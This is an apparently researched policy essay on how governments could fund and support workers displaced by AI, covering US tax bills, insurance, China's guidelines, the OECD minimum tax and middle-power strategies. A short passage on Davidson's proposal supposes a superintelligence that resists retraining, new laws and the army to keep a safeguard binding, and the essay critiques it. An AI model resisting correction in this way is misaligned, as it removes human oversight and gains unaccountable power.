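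Wyden would pay for worker assistance with a new tax on data centre operators' revenue, at a rate not yet decided. Even a low rate could be a heavy burden for an operator with thin margins, because it would owe the tax whether or not it made a profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that in some parts of the country the tax could push the total tax burden above 100 per cent of profits.

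### Insurance against losing an occupation

Another proposal would insure workers against displacement. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Litan (2026) offers what he considers a new and affordable way to protect workers from disruption by AI. He and Lori Kletzer had already proposed wage insurance in 2001 for people who had lost long-held jobs, whatever the cause.

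The cost of such insurance depends mainly on how many people claim. If 2 per cent of insured workers lose their jobs to AI in a year and each receives 20,000 dollars, the annual premium has to be 400 dollars per worker, before administrative costs. If 10 per cent lose their jobs, it has to be 2,000 dollars. A plan that looks affordable to people who expect AI to displace workers slowly may therefore look badly underfunded to people who expect rapid job loss.

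A private company would struggle to sell this insurance. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in the same year, but AI could displace a whole occupation within months, so many workers would claim at once. If the insurance were voluntary, translators would rush to buy it and nurses would not, which would push up the premium until only those who expected to claim would pay it. The scheme would probably have to be compulsory and backed by the government.

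Workers, employers or taxpayers could pay the premium. American states already charge many employers more unemployment tax if their former workers have claimed more benefits. Applying this rule to transition insurance would make replacing people with AI more expensive. It would also make hiring riskier, since every new employee might add to the employer's bill later. A firm unsure whether it will need junior staff in three years might therefore hire even fewer of them.

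### After the midterm elections

Wyden's party, which controlled neither chamber of Congress in October, won both in November. Democrats will have at least 54 of the 100 senators and probably more than 250 of the 435 members of the House, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026). *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, names Wyden as the next chair of the Finance Committee, where he will be able to schedule hearings and votes on his own bill. He will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January.

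His larger obstacle is President Trump, who responded to the results by vowing to veto Democratic legislation, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026). To override a veto, supporters need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With 54 Democrats in the Senate, they would have to win over 13 Republicans there and perhaps 40 in the House. Adjustment policy may not need foreign consent, but an American bill that the president opposes needs two-thirds of the Senate, as a treaty does.

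The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner have proposed a bill that would make companies report more fully on layoffs linked to AI. Its Republican support gives it a better chance than a bill backed only by Democrats. But World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, summarising a New York Times report, noted in October that the bill had stalled, as had similar ones, and that most Republicans followed Trump's hands-off approach to AI. The article also described a proposal by the Democrat Mark Kelly to tax the profits of large technology companies and put the money in a fund for displaced workers.

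Voters may sway some lawmakers. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, almost 80 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers as AI spreads. Akin thinks Congress may find it easier to remove some of the data centres' tax breaks than to pass Wyden's whole tax. Warner's proposal to remove some of these breaks would raise an estimated 29.9 billion dollars over ten years.

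That is about $3 billion a year, enough to give 150,000 displaced workers $20,000 each. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. A fund of this size could pay for a serious trial of wage insurance or help for workers in a few hard-hit occupations, but it could not support a large part of the workforce through a rapid transition.

U.S. states can act without Congress or the president. Brookings points to proposals such as a "right to retraining" and rules that keep a person involved in automated work. States could test such ideas cheaply, although workers in states that do nothing would gain only if Congress later adopted the ones that worked.

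### China's 18-point plan

China approached the problem from the employer's side. In November 2026 the press reported 18 guidelines from the General Office of the State Council, the central government's main administrative office. They cover job creation, the way firms adopt AI, training, employment services, labour rights and the monitoring of risks, as described by Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*

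Under one of them, a company that introduces AI on a large scale would set aside an "unemployment buffer period". It would tell affected employees in advance, retrain them, and help them move to other roles or employers. NDTV Profit's article makes clear that the government only encourages companies to notify affected workers, although its summary says they "must" do so. Some headlines also presented the measure as an obligation.

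| Measure | Who would act | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer period, early notice and help with a new job | Companies introducing AI on a large scale | Encouraged |
| Assessment of the risk to employment | AI projects in fields with market-access rules, if they could significantly affect jobs | The government calls for it, with no reported penalty |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Authorities | Officials should weigh the scale and speed of AI adoption |
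| Shared data, early warnings and emergency plans | Government departments | An instruction to officials |

The risk assessment could have more force than the other requests to companies, because the government controls entry to fields with market-access rules. Officials could delay a project in those fields until the company had a plan for its workers. But the assessment covers only those fields, so a firm that replaces its bookkeepers in an unrestricted industry might never face one.

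The guidelines also leave in place existing law, which may do more for many workers than the buffer period. A Chinese employer that wants to dismiss 20 or more people, or a tenth of its staff, generally has to inform the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead. American law requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs at companies with 100 or more employees. Neither rule helps graduates whom firms decide not to hire.

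Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit reports any funding for companies that offer a buffer period. Local governments may yet provide some, but otherwise the employer pays. Suppose a company replaces 200 clerks, who each earn 8,000 yuan a month, with software. Keeping them for six months costs 9.6 million yuan in wages, while a competitor that gives 30 days' notice pays 1.6 million. The difference of 8 million yuan, before severance pay, gives the company a good reason to skip a step that is only encouraged. State-owned companies may comply anyway, because the government appoints their managers.

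The Chinese plan promises displaced workers career advice, training and help with starting a business. It says that those eligible for unemployment insurance should receive it, and the government wants to improve social security for people in flexible jobs. Wyden's draft has a similar aim for gig workers, but it would create a legal right to an allowance. The reported Chinese guidelines set no amount and no deadline for improving coverage.

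The Chinese government wants AI used throughout industry, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted it. The government now also asks officials to consider whether adoption is too fast for labour-intensive industries. These aims can conflict, and a local official who gets more credit for modern factories than for avoided layoffs will probably favour faster adoption.

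Slowing adoption is also the part of domestic policy that other countries can most easily undermine. If China delays automation in its clothing factories and Vietnam does not, Chinese factories may lose orders, and the workers the delay was meant to protect may lose their jobs anyway. Unemployment benefits are less vulnerable to this because companies can still adopt the technology while the benefits support the people they no longer employ.

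## Public revenue when AI replaces paid work

When a company replaces its clerks with software, the government loses the tax on their wages and pays benefits to some of them. The money that went to their wages becomes profit for the company or its AI supplier, or lower prices for customers. Governments usually tax profits less heavily than wages, and they cannot tax a price cut.

### RAND's four scenarios

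RAND, an American research organisation, expects AI to displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The effect on US federal revenue depends on whether displaced workers find comparable jobs and whether a few AI companies can charge monopoly prices. To estimate that effect, RAND simulated a 10 per cent shock to employment under each combination. The figures below are percentage points of GDP.

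| | AI sold at monopoly prices | AI sold near cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | Business taxes +0.8, labour taxes hold up, total revenue rises | Labour taxes recover, but profits and prices fall |
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | Business taxes +0.2, labour taxes −1.5, a net loss of 1.3 | Labour taxes fall, and so do profits and prices |

RAND assumes that the companies buying AI compete with one another, so they pass any savings on to customers. A monopoly AI supplier can charge almost as much as the replaced workers cost and keep the savings as profit, which the government can tax. If many suppliers compete, or companies can run free models themselves, there is much less profit to tax.

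In an economy of about 30 trillion dollars, a revenue loss of 1.3% of GDP is about 390 billion dollars a year, roughly a thirteenth of federal revenue. Taxes on monopoly profits replace only 0.2 of the 1.5 percentage points lost in taxes on labour. Governments would therefore gain much more revenue from displaced workers finding jobs than from AI companies' profits.

Falling prices would also make government debt harder to repay. If prices and incomes both dropped by 5 per cent, a government that used to collect 100 in tax would collect about 95 but owe its lenders as much as before. The fall in prices is probably the least certain part of RAND's analysis, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2 per cent inflation and would presumably cut interest rates long before prices fell across the whole economy.

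### Why high earners matter most

Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue. RAND's earlier working paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), gives 84 per cent, but that figure appears to include all taxes individuals pay, including those on dividends.

In 2021 the top tenth of earners paid 76 per cent of individual income tax. Their payments made up about a third of all federal revenue. If AI replaced one in ten of these high earners, and their tax disappeared with their jobs, the government would lose about 3 per cent of its revenue, although only 1 per cent of all earners would have lost work. RAND compares the shock to a recession. Chinese imports eliminated a much larger share of jobs in some towns, but factory workers paid much less income tax than the lawyers, analysts and software developers whom RAND expects AI to hit hardest.

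The 3 per cent is an upper estimate. Many high earners also have investments, which they would keep, and 2021 was an unusually good year for share prices.

AI seems to have hurt young workers first, and they pay little tax. When a law firm stops hiring graduates, the Treasury loses almost no revenue that year, but in 15 years the firm will have fewer partners to tax. A government that waits for the damage to appear in its tax receipts may therefore act too late.

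### One job before and after

Suppose a job pays 100,000 dollars a year, of which the government collects 30 per cent, or 30,000. The employer replaces the worker with an AI service that costs 30,000 a year. The employer's profit rises by 70,000, and corporate tax at 21 per cent brings in 14,700. If half the price of the service is profit for the supplier, and the government taxes that 15,000 at the same rate, it collects another 3,150. Its total is then 17,850, which is 12,150 less than before. If the supplier books its profit abroad, the government collects 14,700, which is 15,300 less than before.

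The government loses more if the worker claims benefits, but a new job can reverse the loss. Suppose the worker either claims 10,000 dollars in benefits or finds a job that pays 60,000 dollars, taxed at 25 per cent. The table shows the yearly change in the government's budget.

| What happens to the worker | Supplier's profit taxed at home | Supplier's profit booked abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No new job, no benefits | −12,150 | −15,300 |
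| No new job, 10,000 in benefits | −22,150 | −25,300 |
| New job at 60,000 | +2,850 | −300 |

In the last row, the economy produces more than before because the AI service does the old work while the worker does something new. With these invented numbers, the government can fund the transition from growth only if it can tax the supplier. The right-hand column will usually apply to a country that imports all its AI.

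The example leaves out tax on shareholders. After corporate tax, the two companies have 67,150 dollars of the extra profit left. If they paid out all of it and every shareholder owed 20 per cent, the government would collect another 13,430 dollars and come out slightly ahead, before paying any benefits. In practice, pension funds and foreign investors own many of the shares and pay little or no US tax on them. ITEP, an American tax research group, points out that owners of AI shares also owe no tax on a rise in value until they sell. Much of the revenue problem therefore comes from taxes on capital that the government postpones or never collects.

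### Whether growth will cover the loss

The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. It calculates that tax revenue would drop below the previous year's 4.7 trillion dollars only if labour's share of income fell from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined by an average of 0.1 per cent a year.

This is a good reason not to expect revenue to collapse next year. But in ITIF's model, revenue would have grown to 4.9 trillion dollars with a stable labour share, so each percentage point drop in that share reduces annual revenue by about 40 billion dollars. If the share fell by one point a year for ten years, revenue could rise every year and still end up about 400 billion dollars lower than it would have been with a stable share, while spending on pensions and health care kept growing.

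AI could also make the whole economy grow faster. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the federal deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036. They think effects specific to AI, such as income support for displaced workers and a shift of income to lightly taxed capital, could offset more than half of this gain. In World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, an extra half percentage point of annual productivity growth lowers federal debt in 2056 from 175 to 136 per cent of GDP, still well above the 101 per cent of 2026.

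### The token tax before Congress

On 6 August 2026 the Democrat Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a token tax, in the House of Representatives. Even when unemployment is 5 per cent or lower, large AI companies would owe either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

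The bill's rates follow the U-4 unemployment rate, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them, so it would respond to displacement a little sooner than the official rate used in Wyden's draft.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, colleges and non-profit groups to hire people for work such as building housing or caring for children. The jobs would be full-time, with health cover and paid leave, and up to a fifth of the money could go to training. The programme would create jobs like the one that makes such a difference in the worked example, although the government would pay the wages.

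The starting rates would raise little revenue. If taxable AI sales came to 200 billion dollars, a 3 per cent tax would raise 6 billion, enough to fund 75,000 jobs at 80,000 dollars each. In the worked example, the tax would raise 900 dollars, against 12,150 in lost revenue. Because the tax would also reduce taxable profits, the rate would have to be about 51 per cent to close the gap. Even at that rate, the AI service would cost about 45,000 dollars, less than half of what the worker did.

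The sponsors also expect the tax to save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automation, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An employer owes 7,650 dollars in payroll tax on a salary of 100,000 dollars and none on software, so a levy of 900 dollars offsets less than an eighth of that advantage.

In The American Prospect, Casar argues that the tax is workable because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. This is true of companies that sell access to a model, but a company that runs a free model on its own computers is harder to tax. The bill would tax such a company only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, and most employers could describe the same software as help for their staff.

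The House referred the bill to two committees and has not voted on it. Like Wyden's, it lapses in early January, and a new version would face the same veto threat. OpenAI has urged governments to tax automated labour and the returns on AI capital, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposals in Congress.

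### The case against taxing a productive input

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, oppose taxing AI that businesses use in production, at least while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They rely on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that a government should tax what consumers buy, not what companies buy to produce it.

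Suppose AI can do a task for 30 dollars and a person can for 32. A 10 per cent token tax raises the price of AI to 33, so a company hires the person. The government collects nothing, and the task costs 2 dollars more than necessary. If the government taxed the finished product instead, the company would choose the cheaper method and the government would still collect revenue. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens only at the point of final use, such as a household's chatbot subscription. A value-added tax (VAT) can do this because it refunds the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. Casar's bill would also tax sales to businesses.

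The argument assumes that the person would otherwise do something else worth 32 dollars. If he would be unemployed, society gives up very little by having him do the task, and using AI may be more wasteful. Korinek and Lockwood also cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that taxing machines that replace workers can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly, because the tax encourages companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

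Existing taxes already favour machines over workers. American companies pay payroll tax on wages but not on machines, and they can write off software and equipment faster than these lose value. A small tax on AI tokens might correct some of that bias. Cutting the payroll tax would do so more directly, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### Taxes on profits, capital and consumption

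RAND suggests replacing the employer's payroll tax with a higher tax on profits, which would require roughly doubling the present effective rate on business income. At 42 per cent, the two companies in the worked example would owe 35,700 dollars on their 85,000 dollars of extra profit, more than the old job generated in tax. But the supplier would save 42 cents for every dollar of profit it moved to a country with no tax, up from 21 cents now.

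Another of RAND's options is a corporate tax whose rate rises with profit per worker. This would reward companies for keeping their staff, but companies could also lower their rate by hiring more people or buying businesses with many employees. An AI company with $1 billion in profit and 1,000 employees makes $1 million per worker. If it bought a cleaning contractor with 9,000 employees and little profit, that figure would fall to about $100,000 without saving any jobs from automation.

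Taxing long-term capital gains like wages would raise at least 100 billion dollars a year by RAND's estimate, about a quarter of the 390 billion lost when displaced workers find no new jobs. Investors could delay paying the tax by holding on to their shares.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-off levy at the same rate on existing wealth. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, 100 dollars of wages buys goods worth 80 dollars before tax, the same as after a 20 per cent wage tax. Unlike a wage tax, the consumption tax is also paid by shareholders who live on AI profits.

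A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend nearly all they have. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this with an equal payment to everyone. Rich owners can also put off spending for decades, so some of the revenue may arrive long after displaced workers need it. European governments could raise their existing VAT, while the United States would have to create a national one.

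Later, consumption taxes could also fail if AI systems used most of the economy's resources for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments then tax the capital those systems accumulate. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent. Finance ministries don't have to make that decision yet, but they could usefully start improving their consumption taxes now.

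### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owns shares in AI companies has some insurance against losing wage tax revenue. If AI replaces many workers, the shares will probably be worth a lot. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will do badly, but people will keep their jobs and go on paying tax.

Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans yearly, according to Thomson Reuters. Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies affected. If the shares were worth a trillion dollars and earned 4 per cent a year, the fund could pay each American about 120 dollars a year.

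It is hard to persuade investors that a one-time tax will not be repeated. An investor who sees a 20 per cent chance of another 50 per cent levy will expect to lose a tenth of any new investment. Korinek and Lockwood consider levies on existing capital impractical for this reason, although an unexpected levy would not discourage investments already made. They see more promise in governments using tax revenue to buy shares, which costs money at the start but doesn't frighten investors.

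A public stake in AI companies would also give the government a reason to resist international limits on frontier AI. If a treaty capped training and halved the value of a trillion-dollar fund, every citizen who received payments from the fund would lose money. The fund could reduce this conflict by holding shares across the whole economy, but it would then provide weaker insurance against AI replacing paid work.

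### Where tax policy needs other countries

A government can tax wages and household purchases without foreign help, since most workers and customers stay in the country. Profits are easier to move abroad. Without moving its engineers, an AI company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. Its other offices then pay the subsidiary to use the software, which reduces the company's taxable profit at home.

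The global minimum tax limits how much this saves. Under rules negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. If the supplier in the worked example books its 15,000 dollars of profit in a country with no tax, governments can collect a top-up tax of up to 2,250 dollars. The low-tax country has the first claim. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains that if that country does not collect, the parent company's country can, followed by other countries where the group operates.

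Moving the profit then saves the supplier 900 dollars instead of 3,150. If the home tax rate were 42 per cent, moving it would save 4,050 dollars even with the minimum tax, so a country that wants to tax profits much more heavily needs other countries to agree to a higher minimum. The rules also exempt some profit linked to payroll and physical assets, so a company with an expensive data centre in a low-tax country could avoid the minimum tax on part of its income there.

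The country where a worker lost their job may get none of the top-up tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey expect large windfalls from the minimum tax. The agreement makes tax havens less attractive to companies, but it does not fund retraining in the places where jobs are lost.

More than 60 countries had introduced the minimum tax by August 2026. However, EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that a deal on 5 January exempted American groups from most of it. Foreign governments may no longer top up the tax on an American company's profits in third countries. Mayer Brown (2026) traces the deal to a G7 agreement in June 2025, which accepted that existing American taxes on these companies were strict enough. Low-tax countries may still collect their own top-up.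 Ireland will keep doing so under a bill that should pass by the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer this outcome to abandoning the tax. They are probably right, since the remaining top-up taxes make tax havens less useful even to American companies. But the exemption covers the United States, home to most frontier AI developers outside China. As with the September call on frontier models, many countries take part but the most important one is not bound.

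A government that cannot tax an AI company's profits could tax its sales instead, but it would risk American retaliation. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, whatever trade deals it has signed, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). More than a dozen countries already have such taxes. His legal power to carry out the threat is uncertain, because the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February.

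European leaders discussed such a tax in late November despite the threat. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has proposed a 3 per cent EU levy on revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation and the use of customers' data. He expects it to raise 5.2 billion euros a year, according to the Greek news site Flash.gr. As described, the levy would apply to Google and Meta but not to sales of AI services, so it would have to be reworded to replace the tax revenue from wages lost to AI. It also needs the consent of every member state, and Ireland opposes it, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

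Washington has other ways to apply pressure. On 25 November it proposed tariffs of up to 15 per cent on EU goods over excess factory capacity, or 20 per cent if consultations go badly, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. The proposal is unrelated to digital taxes, but it shows the scale of the risk. EU countries export goods worth roughly 500 billion euros a year to the United States, so five extra percentage points would cost about 25 billion, nearly five times what Costa's levy would raise. American buyers would bear part of that cost. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* reports that further investigations are coming, including one into "digital discrimination". It also quotes a European diplomat who thinks there is little left to lose because much of what Europe feared from Washington has already happened.

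An international agreement would remove the reason for this fight. At the end of October, countries asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, but that plan will not produce revenue soon. Until there is an agreement, governments outside the United States can rely most safely on VAT. It applies to Mistral and OpenAI subscriptions alike, which makes it harder for Washington to call it a tax on American companies. The customer's country also collects it regardless of where the supplier books its profit.

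## Countries without frontier developers: where the choice is hardest

A government that imports all its AI can collect VAT on it, but it has little say over the companies that build it. Many governments learned this on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in Lawfare. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the subsequent rush for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself.

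### Why American labour policy may not transfer

Leicht argues in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* that governments outside the United States will fail if they copy American plans for displaced workers. He expects AI to displace workers earlier and faster in their countries, because he thinks American firms will lead in using AI well, and a firm whose staff already use AI well gains less by replacing them with agents. He also expects American entrepreneurs to create more of the new jobs.

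Other countries would have less money to respond with. Income would move abroad to American developers and chip companies, and what stayed at home would shift from wages to more lightly taxed profits. They could not easily solve this through regulation either. A country that restricts AI makes its own firms less competitive, and the US government might retaliate through trade, military support or access to the models. Leicht doesn't expect American sympathy, since US politicians could present office work lost to American AI agents as jobs coming home. That would be bleak for the Philippines, where call centres and other outsourcing employ well over a million people.

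The evidence so far does not show countries without frontier developers losing jobs first. The clearest sign of harm is among young American workers, while the Danish study found almost no effect up to 2024. That could change as companies everywhere adopt agents.

The argument about tax depends on how much foreign suppliers can charge for AI. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives two reasons for optimism: inventors of general-purpose technologies have often captured a small share of the gains, and most of the factories, skilled workers and business relationships that AI needs are outside the United States. Leicht replies that agents need elaborate training for particular tasks, so they will be harder for rivals to copy than general models. Agents' prices over the next few years should show who is right.

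Leicht's argument is stronger for regulating developers, but adjustment policy mostly regulates employers. Germany can require notice of layoffs or subsidise shorter hours without any leverage over OpenAI. Many rich countries also already have better unemployment insurance than the United States, so they have little reason to copy Senator Wyden's draft.

He has no more faith in a pause. He objects that a slowdown would affect the United States and China unequally, and he doubts that its supporters would stay together. People who dislike AI because of jobs, electricity use or safety might together win a domestic ban on new models, but he suspects that many would then drop out. That would leave a few safety campaigners to push for a treaty with China, and the ban would achieve little without one.

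### Data centres in return for access

Leicht would rather these countries became hard to replace. As AI makes intelligence cheap, he expects what AI cannot supply to become more valuable. In an earlier essay, he suggests Dutch chip-making machines, Japanese and Korean robots, German factories, and industrial data from Israel and Singapore as candidates. Governments would help these industries adopt AI and screen foreign buyers, who may recognize a robotics factory's future value before its owners do. The governments could then bargain for access to models, or perhaps for a share of AI companies' profits.

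A country with no such industry could offer land and electricity. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American developers are short of computing power to run their models for customers. A government that could get a one-gigawatt data centre running within one to two years might ask in return for a written promise that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in its own market. He would make the deal with the company because Washington brings in unrelated demands, as when it brought up food safety standards during technology talks with Britain. If the US government later cut off foreign customers, a company with data centres abroad would have a reason to lobby for exemptions.

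The main difficulty is building data centres quickly. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than 500 million dollars over its life. At the same rate, a centre ten times as large would lose over 5 billion. Local opposition can easily cause such a delay. *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 68 per cent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, and 15 per cent said they would support one.

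The deal also protects a country least in an emergency, because a contract with Anthropic does not bind the Commerce Department. Leicht points out that the June order left foreigners no worse off than Americans, who lost the models too, but that does not help a bank that had built its work around them. The data centre would not make up for many lost jobs either, because it needs few staff once running. It might secure access and some tax revenue, but displaced clerks would still need other help.

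### Easier dismissal and subsidised first jobs

Leicht also wants employers to be able to move or dismiss people more easily. He argues that if the law keeps people in work that AI does better, their employers will lose to competitors run mostly by AI agents. Unemployment might stay at 5 per cent for another year or two and then reach 15 per cent when those employers fail.

American experience counts against relying on easy dismissal. US employers can dismiss people more easily than employers in most rich countries, yet the places that lost jobs to Chinese imports recovered very slowly. Denmark combines easy dismissal with retraining and with benefits of up to 90 per cent of previous pay, below a ceiling, for up to two years. Because the retraining and benefits are the expensive part, a government short of revenue may be tempted to make dismissal easier now and promise the support for later.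 Such support can lapse, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did in the US, so passing both measures in one law would be fairer.

Leicht accepts that governments must compensate the losers. He thinks wage insurance suits a 55-year-old factory worker better than a 23-year-old programmer, who wants a career as well as an income. He therefore suggests subsidising junior jobs until young people have learned enough to be useful alongside AI. Suppose the subsidy is 15,000 dollars a year and employers would have filled 70 per cent of the subsidised jobs anyway. Each additional job then costs 50,000 dollars a year (15,000 / 0.3). That could be worth paying to start a 40-year career, but less so if AI also takes over the jobs these workers would move into next.

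### A joint model for 500 billion dollars

Access deals depend on American goodwill, so a country that wants certain access would need its own frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of democracies could build one for about 500 billion dollars over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later.

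| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to soften domestic opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including pay to match American developers | 65 |
| Rented and government-owned computing power in the meantime | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
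| Use of foreign AI agents to write code | 3 |

These items total 486 to 511 billion. Leicht calls them informed guesses, and some look rough. For instance, he budgets 10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his proposed salaries of 5 to 8 million dollars a year, they would cost at most 4.8 billion over four years.

The computing budget may be too small. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the hardware for an American national project at around 230 billion dollars a year, while Leicht's figure comes to about 70 to 75 billion. He argues that the joint project would need less because it would have few customers at first, but that would not help much if the United States pooled its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, Leicht also expects the cost to rise by about 100 billion dollars for every six months of delay, so by December 2026 it would have been nearer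 600 billion.

Getting American chips is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 25 trillion dollars a year, and 125 billion is about half a per cent of that. But the project needs American chips, and Washington could refuse to export them. To deter this, Leicht would have the coalition threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines and, if South Korea joins, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on both, would then lobby for the project. The coalition would therefore be threatening the supplier of its own 3 million chips. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries build with American technology, so Washington could retaliate by restricting that equipment.

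Members might defect too, since the United States could offer any one of them a generous separate deal. If the project needed all six partners and each had a 90 per cent chance of staying for four years, the chance of all six staying would be 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money in advance so that leaving is expensive.

A joint model would also work against both policies that governments are trying to fund. The 125 billion dollars a year it would cost could instead pay 20,000 dollars each to 6.25 million displaced workers. It would also add another frontier developer. In the earlier example of five developers with a 2 per cent yearly risk each, a sixth raises the total yearly risk from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. Leicht could answer that more governments would have a say over how the world uses AI, which he thinks makes reckless decisions less likely. The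 members would also have something to offer in a treaty on restraint.

Leicht himself concludes that the project will not happen. Replying on Substack in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing. Doing nothing would be a mistake, because a country can improve its unemployment insurance or join a safety agreement without owning a frontier model.

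### Three other plans

Davidson also advises middle powers against building their own frontier model. He proposes that they bargain with the United States while they are still valuable to it in its contest with China. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy in return for the same access to frontier AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

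That threat is the weakest part of the plan. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe depend on American military protection, and supplying chips to America's main rival would put that protection at risk. Davidson grants that the idea is far outside present politics. He also suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word, though it is hard to imagine any president agreeing to them.

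As a backup, Davidson wants superintelligence, if anyone builds it, to refuse to help one state crush another. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else but could not use its AI to conquer them. To make this binding, however, the AI would have to resist retraining, new laws and even the army, which would give it permanent political power. He compares checking such a safeguard to predicting who would win a civil war. Allies could more usefully start with his smaller requests, such as seeing the rules that govern AI inside the US government and having military AI obey international law.

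The group AIGS Canada combines the two policies most directly. Tessari L'Allié (2025) writes in *Preparing for the AI Crisis* that Canada cannot protect its citizens from smarter-than-human AI on its own and so should lead talks on a global agreement. The plan called for a permanent task force under the prime minister and a summit by early 2026. At home, Canada would strengthen its cyber defences, build computing capacity, and prepare for lower income tax receipts and more people needing help.

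All of the plan's deadlines have passed. Canada signed the September call and the Paris Call, but both ask much less of developers than the agreement AIGS Canada had in mind. The claim that preparation at home would strengthen Canada's negotiating position is convincing for cyber defence and computing power. It is less convincing for benefits, since better unemployment insurance in Canada is unlikely to win concessions from Beijing. Benefits could still help diplomacy, because a prime minister who isn't facing mass protests over jobs has more time for it.

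A third plan puts adoption first. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) tells middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies, since others have already won the race to build it. Leicht and Ball (2026) wrote the paper, which the Carnegie Endowment also published, so it is not independent support for Leicht's view. Using AI well should raise productivity, and a richer country can afford more generous benefits. But adoption may also make job losses come sooner. The paper's executive summary lists as open questions how to guarantee access to foreign models and how to support citizens when revenue moves abroad, the two problems that make these countries' position so difficult.

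### What the two policies compete for

International governance would take little money away from adjustment policy. A team of 200 negotiators, engineers and lawyers at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Wage insurance that paid 100,000 people an average of $4,000 would cost $400 million, and a large rise in unemployment would cost billions. If a government abolished the diplomatic team, it could insure only another 12,500 workers.

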